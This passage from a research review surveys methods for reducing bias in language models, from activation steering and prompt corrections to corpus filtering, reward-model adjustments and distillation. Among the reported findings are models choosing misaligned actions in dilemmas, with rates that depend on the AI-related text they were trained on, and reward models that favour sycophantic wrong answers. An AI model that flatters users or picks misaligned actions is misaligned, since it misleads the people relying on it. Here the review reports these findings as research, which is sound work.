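A direction may not represent the bias at all. Huang and colleagues first compared prompts with and without an instruction to be careful. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly even at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, so they concluded that it was detecting the instruction. They then added similar advice about mental shortcuts to both prompts, writing in one that shortcuts usually work and in the other that they can cause errors. This comparison is fairer, but the resulting direction could still represent the advice more than the bias.

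Steering with these directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but random directions did about as well. At a fixed strength, the bias score fell by an average of 0.120 with the learned directions and 0.113 with random ones. Across four groups of biases in two models, none of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random directions did slightly better in three. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disrupting the model, because a model counts as unbiased on the benchmark items if it gives the same useless answer with and without the biasing detail.

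The tests of other abilities mostly used weaker steering than the main result:

| Model and group of biases | Strength for largest reported gains | Strength in ability tests | Bias reduction at that strength | Average change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6% | +0.1 |
| Llama, presentation of information | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5% | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 9% | −0.9 |
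| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 |
| Qwen, presentation of information | 3.0 | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 |

The claim that Llama lost almost no ability therefore applies to a reduction of 5% to 9%, not to the headline figure. In a preliminary test on elementary questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. CogBias did not cover confirmation bias.

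Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, provide better evidence that the direction can matter. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added misleading cues, such as a user's wrong suggestion or examples with wrong answers. They computed a direction from the difference between cases where the model followed the cue and cases where it did not. Steering against this direction corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues caused, compared with under 5% for a random direction of the same strength. They tested each direction on a set of questions they had not used to compute it.

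At least 90% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct, but losing even a small share of them can outweigh the gain from correcting errors. Suppose a cue makes a model wrong on 200 questions and leaves it right on 800. If a method corrects 15% of the errors but spoils 5% of the correct answers, the model gains 30 right answers and loses 40. The experiment tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

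Steering that improves a model's average behaviour can still make individual answers worse. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary steering moves behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Stronger steering may not help. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that the unwanted behaviour partly returned in several models when steering became too strong.

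### MoLaCE and slanted questions

Kim and Torr designed MoLaCE to avoid choosing a single steering strength. It targets the framing of the question, such as whether a user asks for evidence that MSG is harmful or evidence that it isn't. They first compute a direction from a few pairs of questions with opposite framings. For each new question, the model produces next-word probabilities at several steering strengths, from −3 to 3. MoLaCE then mixes these probabilities, weighting each strength according to how closely the question's activations match the direction.

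The weights seem to matter, because mixing all strengths equally did much worse. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for Mistral-7B and on MMLU, a broad exam, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Framing of the question | Mistral, TruthfulQA | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64% → 74% | 63% → 67% |
| Positive | 57% → 81% | 63% → 67% |
| Negative | 52% → 79% | 64% → 67% |
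| Right under all three | 30% → 59% | 59% → 50% |

Mistral became more accurate and more consistent. Llama became slightly more accurate under each framing, but the share of questions it answered correctly under all three fell by nine points. Its answers must therefore have depended more on the framing than before, even though MoLaCE is meant to reduce that dependence. Average accuracy alone would not show this change.

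The method also needs extra computation for each steering strength, and Kim and Torr tested it only on small models. A user can get part of the benefit without the extra computation by asking a neutral question, such as what current evidence shows about the health effects of MSG in small doses. Without steering, Mistral did 12 points better on neutral questions than on negative ones.

### Correcting a slant does not correct unequal weighting

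None of these steering experiments measured whether a model gives evidence for and against its view equal weight. A method can remove a slant and leave confirmation bias untouched, or the reverse. Take a model like model B in the quellin example, with log odds of 2.0 for its favoured answer, an upward shift of 1.0 and a downward shift of 0.5. If these shifts simply add up, four results on each side have the following effect:

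| What the user corrects | Log odds at the start | After four results on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 (probability 0.88) | 4.0 (0.98) |
| The slant only | 0.0 (0.50) | 2.0 (0.88) |
| The weighting only | 2.0 (0.88) | 2.0 (0.88) |
| Both | 0.0 (0.50) | 0.0 (0.50) |

In the second row, the model starts out neutral but weighs balanced evidence unequally, which brings the whole slant back. If the unequal weighting depends on already having a view, the slant would return more slowly or not at all. In the third row, the model treats new evidence fairly but keeps its initial view.

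The most practical way to correct a slant is to supply evidence in the prompt. In the ConflictBank experiment, putting the original evidence back in the prompt restored answers that training on conflicting text had changed. A user can search for evidence on each side separately, remove articles that repeat the same study, and give the model the rest without indicating which answer is wanted. The selection should reflect the state of the evidence, so a question on which nearly all good studies agree does not need equal numbers of articles on each side. This method requires extra searching and a longer prompt, and it fails if the search results are themselves skewed or if the model gives one side less weight.

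Steering can also target a slant directly. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Removing that direction made a description of Bernie Sanders neutral, but the model still continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument and opposed repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests a single direction may capture only part of the partisan signal. Strengthening the direction could reverse the model's stance, but it also produced apparently invented quotations from real politicians. Even with the direction removed, one answer began with a made-up newspaper byline.

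One possible way to correct unequal weighting, based on Bayes' rule and not on an experiment, is to separate judging the evidence from drawing the conclusion. The user shows the model each study in a fresh conversation and asks how probable its result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The user then multiplies the resulting likelihood ratios outside the model. This prevents the model from discounting a study while combining it with others, but its judgment of each study may still be biased. To check for this, the user can reverse a study's result, leave the methods unchanged, and see whether the model's rating of its reliability changes.

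### Checking for overcorrection and narrow gains

A correction can go too far and reverse the bias. In the Kyoto experiments, GPT-4 slightly preferred longer answers before the warning (a score of 0.031) and slightly preferred shorter ones after it (−0.011). The change is tiny, and an unsigned score would not show the reversal.

For confirmation bias, the user should look at the upward and downward shifts separately, as in the quellin experiment. Suppose these are 1.0 and 0.5 before a warning, and a fair reasoner would shift by 1.39 each way:

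| Result after the warning | Upward shift | Downward shift | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | The warning worked |
| B | 0.4 | 1.2 | The model now favours evidence against its view |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | The model now almost ignores evidence |

Results A and C both have an asymmetry of zero, so asymmetry alone would not distinguish a good correction from a harmful one.

Overcorrection can also make a model refuse to answer. Adas and colleagues included settled facts in their questions, such as whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Such questions are a good check because a warning that makes the model hedge on them has made it less useful without making it fairer.

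The user can test whether the content of a correction matters by comparing it with a dummy version. For a prompt, this could be an equally long instruction to read the question carefully. For steering, it should be a random direction of the same strength. Comparison with a random direction cast doubt on the CogBias result.

Finally, a correction that works on one test may not work on other tasks. When Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Think-in-Opposites to their second game, about objects that switch on a machine, average success rose from 52% to 62% in five thinking models. In four models without thinking it stayed at about 44%, although the same prompt had helped most models of this kind in the number game. Changing the task is a stronger check than rewording the original questions. A user who has tuned a correction on multiple-choice questions should test it again on open-ended questions,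 new topics, and the kind of documents the model will have to read.

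## Reducing bias through training data and training methods

A developer can try to prevent a bias by changing the text a model learns from, or correct it later by changing the examples and human judgments used in fine-tuning. Changing the text is the obvious remedy for skewed data, but testing it is expensive, and one of the most ambitious attempts included no test of whether it worked.

### Filtering by source and topic

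TildeOpen is a base model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Its developers at Tilde, a Latvian company, worried that Russian state propaganda on the web would end up in its answers. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe how they tried to remove it:

1. They deleted documents in every language from blacklisted sites. The blacklists covered outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.
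2. They examined what was left and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text.
3. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together.
4. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

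The first step was partly a legal duty, because EU law bans distributing content from several Russian outlets. The topic filter exists because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people can say about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects favours the state's view partly because expressing other views is illegal.

Nobody measured whether the filter changed the model's output. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test for political bias because, they say, suitable tests do not exist for most of the languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so a second full run without the filter would have been impractical. A test requiring less compute would be to continue training two copies of the finished model, one on filtered Russian text and one on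 unfiltered, and ask both the same questions in Russian.

The topic filter also removes documents regardless of which side they take. Suppose the Russian text contains 900 documents that support the war and 100 that oppose it, and the filter catches 95% of each. That leaves 45 supporting and 5 opposing, so the skew level is still 90%. The filter would help only if the number of one-sided documents matters as well as their share, or if text in other languages fills the gap. The filter also deletes Russian-language criticism of the war that a developer might want to keep. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may also remove social and cultural nuances found in places such as forums.

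### Adding text instead of removing it

A controlled experiment on another subject suggests that adding documents can work better than deleting them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about badly behaved AI teaches models to behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They then described dilemmas to each model and counted how often it chose the misaligned action:

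| Training text | Dilemmas like those in the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained with good examples kept its advantage after all the models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. In one comparison, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained with bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one, so differences between base models do not always persist after later training. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

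These results concern an AI's conduct, so they may not apply to bias on factual questions. The added documents also showed the right choice in similar dilemmas, so adding them was closer to teaching the model the answer than to rebalancing its training data. The error bars cover variation between prompt wordings, but not between training runs.

If a corpus has 900 documents on one side of a disputed claim and 100 on the other, a developer can balance them by deleting 800 or adding 800. Deleting 800 discards most of the corpus's material on the subject. Using each of the 100 opposing documents nine times would balance the count, but it would add no evidence and would encourage memorisation. Bergmanis and colleagues used documents in scarce languages at most 2.5 times, partly for this reason. New documents avoid both problems if they contain real evidence rather than new wordings of the same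 claim. Whether deleting or adding documents, the developer has to target the skew deliberately, since *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that ordinary filtering and curation had only a limited effect on the political content of a corpus.

### Balanced relative to what?

Before rebalancing a corpus, the developer has to choose a target. Suppose 98% of specialists and 70% of the public accept a factual claim. Three reasonable-sounding targets give very different sets of 1,000 documents:

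| Target | For | Against | Odds if the model copies the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 1:1 |
| Public opinion | 700 | 300 | 2.3:1 |
| Specialist opinion | 980 | 20 | 49:1 |

Giving each side an equal share of the training data would teach the model that a nearly settled question is wide open. Specialist opinion is a better guide on factual questions, but the share of specialists who accept a claim is not the probability that it is true. If they all rely on the same weak study, even unanimous agreement is weak evidence for the claim.

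Specialists cannot settle questions of value the way they can settle questions of fact. Economists can estimate what a tax would do, but not how much a society should care about equality. Public opinion seems more relevant, but a model may have users in a hundred countries, so the developer has to decide which public to consider. Representing two parties equally is no more neutral, because it leaves out everyone who agrees with neither. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* points out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and suggests an alternative target: a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue and recommend a policy.

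In the same study, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B toward a different goal, equal treatment of the two sides. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Another model rated political answers by how close they came to the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing text. It multiplied this rating by a helpfulness rating, so that evasive answers scored low. It rated answers to other prompts on helpfulness alone.

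After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model wrote more evenly about paired topics such as gun control and gun rights, and its score for even wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Its "helpfulness consistency" score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, but despite its name, this score is an average over separate answers, so a model could raise it by helping one side more. An existing test of paired requests from opposing sides is a better check, and the model's score on it rose from 82% to 98%. The trained model also inherits any imbalance between the two reference texts.

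### Teaching a model to test its own guesses

A balanced corpus can remove a slant, but it may not change how a model looks for evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train this behavior directly through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher played the rule-discovery game 1,600 times with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and each game had 45 tests, which gave 72,000 examples. The student saw the same game history with the plain prompt and learned to produce the teacher's reasoning and next test, so that it would not need the Think-in-Opposites instructions.

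The examples included failed games, because the aim was to teach testing, not the right answers. Training took two to four days on one or two high-end GPUs. These are the results with the plain prompt, on sets of rules that did not appear in training:

| Student | Teacher | Games solved | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% → 35% | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | 21% → 44% | 0.15 → 0.22 |
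| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 21% → 59% | 0.15 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 41% → 64% | 0.14 → 0.33 |

(The study's significance test lists a gain of 44 points for the third row, which would make its final figure 65%.) The improvement in games solved narrowly missed statistical significance in the first row (p = 0.053) but was clearly significant in the others.

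The second row shows that much of the small model's gain came from copying a larger model. The larger model had no special prompt, and the rise in the small model's I:C ratio was not significant, but the small model's success rate still doubled. Adding the Think-in-Opposites prompt to the same larger model raised the small model's success rate by a further 15 points, which is a better estimate of the prompt's effect.

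Jhaveri and colleagues then tested the self-taught models on the Blicket test, the game about objects that switch on a machine. Success rose from 57% to 77% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but only from 32% to 34% in the small one. The original models did better than the self-taught ones when given a version of the prompt written for this game, succeeding 86% and 40% of the time. A developer who knows the task in advance may therefore do better with a prompt, while training is more useful for tasks that have no prompt written for them.

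The last test used difficult maths problems. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers said so and let it try again, up to five times. The small model's final score rose from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The large model's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, were not significant. Jhaveri and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the small model became better at correcting itself. However, a model that varied its answers more would also solve more problems in six attempts. Training the small model on its own *plain* games would show how much of the gain came from further training of any kind.

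Distillation can also teach models methods for avoiding stereotypes. The two best approaches that Raj and colleagues compared were guided revision with and without distillation. These approaches reduced bias by up to 14.8% on kinds the models had not seen, but the added benefit of distillation is less clear.

### Giving less weight to biased human feedback

Many developers next train the language model using human preferences between pairs of answers. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If people systematically choose biased answers, the reward model will learn to reward the bias.

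Reward models usually assume that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A chosen) = logistic(β × (reward of A − reward of B)), where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

The rationality parameter β says how reliably people choose the better answer. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time when β is 1 and about half the time when β is close to 0. A choice with a low β therefore carries almost no information about the rewards. Developers normally use one β for all choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own:

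β = logistic(*k* × (θ − *D*))

Here *D* is another language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets where β starts to fall sharply, and *k* sets how sharply.

Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the unbiased one. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting reward is 1.10 (ln 3) higher for the biased answer. Other fixed values change the size of this gap but not its direction. Now suppose *k* is 10, θ is 0.5, and the judge sets *D* at 0.9 for the biased choices and 0.1 for the unbiased one. Their β values are then logistic(−4) = 0.018 and logistic(4) = 0.982. The best-fitting reward is now 3.6 higher for the unbiased answer, because the low β gives the three biased choices little influence on the fit.

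Horter and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, whose creators gave permission to train on them. They simulated the human choices and counted how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time:

| Biased to unbiased choices in training | Fixed β of 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
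| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. Results improved by over 80 points for the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but hardly improved for the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. The judge also needed correction, so the researchers checked it on 20 labelled examples for each bias and reversed its verdicts where they were systematically wrong.

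Real annotators' choices are harder to classify than those of the simulated annotators, which were all clearly biased or unbiased. The benchmark also defined which answers were unbiased. Some of its items count a sensible response to new information as bias, so training on them could teach a model to ignore relevant information. A judge that favors one view could do similar harm by treating sound choices that contradict that view as biased.

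### Biases in the reward model itself

Even careful developers end up with biased reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a standard ranking. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. On questions the models otherwise judged correctly, they preferred a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user had suggested it. The first bias might make a language model less likely to say it is unsure after seeing counter-evidence, and the second rewards sycophancy.

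An earlier correction for length bias had also gone too far. An older reward model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove that preference, but these models penalised correct answers for being long.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer, and average accuracy on a general test fell by at most 0.8 points. It did not work for sycophancy, because they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without unwanted effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. They mostly tested the reward models, not language models trained with them.

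Better feedback may not remove every bias, because a reward model is itself built from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom more than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about love and relationships. The difference remained when both were trained on identical human preferences, and it was already present in the base models. This fits the cross-tuning evidence that a base model influences what later training produces.

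### Neutral answers over a partisan structure

Training can also change what a model says without removing what it has learned. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a later version trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. Both received 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The later version described several views each time.

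Tam projected both models' internal states onto a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The range of scores shrank from 1.75 in the base model to 0.40 in the later model. Five components that represented political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the later model. When Tam strengthened two of them, for attacks on Biden and progressive advocacy, the base model's text became partisan but the later model's stayed balanced. In Tam's previous study, however, strengthening the whole partisan direction had made the later model reverse its stance. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without deleting it.

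Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Tam notes that the partisan direction came from the later model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Strengthening a component shifted the score by the same amount in both models, but arithmetic guarantees this, so it isn't evidence of what training preserved. A base model continues a text in its existing voice, while a chatbot answers a user, so the balanced style may come partly from instruction tuning in general. The steering result is the best evidence that the structure remains usable.

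Whether this matters depends on how the model will be used. A model needs to know what partisans believe in order to describe both sides or recognise propaganda, so deleting that knowledge would be a mistake. If the answers stay balanced in every situation users meet, the internal structure does them no harm. But 84 prompts cover few situations. Tam notes that forced-choice questionnaires often show a left lean where open-ended prompts show balance, and in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, stating a user's politics changed the answers substantially. Later training could also undo the correction. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining.

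To find out whether a bias could return, a developer can repeat the original test under conditions likely to bring it back:

- with forced-choice as well as open-ended questions;
- in long conversations that gradually reveal the user's politics;
- with the first few words of a partisan answer already written;
- after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

A further test is to take the corrected model and a similar model that never had the bias, and train both on small amounts of skewed text. If the corrected model shows the bias after 100 documents but the other model takes 1,000, the correction was shallow. Monitoring the internal direction can give an early warning, but only a change in the answers shows that the bias is back.

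### Comparing the methods by stage

| Stage and method | What it can change | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: filter text | Slant, along with knowledge of the topic | A second run to test it, about 20,000 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model | Not measured for TildeOpen; moderate effect in one experiment on AI conduct |
| Late pretraining: add documents | Slant | About a tenth of a run, plus writing the documents | Large effect in the same experiment |
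| Fine-tuning: imitate prompted behaviour | How a model looks for evidence | Two to four days on one or two GPUs | Good on new rules, mixed on other tasks |
| Reinforcement learning: reward equal treatment | Tone and helpfulness towards each side | About 1,000 prompts and a judge | Large effect in one model |
| Human feedback: adjust β | Biases that the judge can recognise | A judgment on every choice, plus some labelled examples | Large effect, but with simulated choices |
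| Reward model: remove a direction | Preferences about length, hedging and position | No retraining of the reward model | Good for reward models, limited for the models they train |

None of these experiments separately measured how much supporting and opposing evidence changed a model's answers, so none shows that training can correct unequal weighting. Distillation may be the easiest method to adapt. A teacher model could rate the strength of each piece of evidence in a separate conversation, a program could combine the ratings with Bayes' rule, and a student model could learn to give the resulting probability directly. The training set would need equally strong evidence on both sides, and the test would need topics absent from the student's training data.
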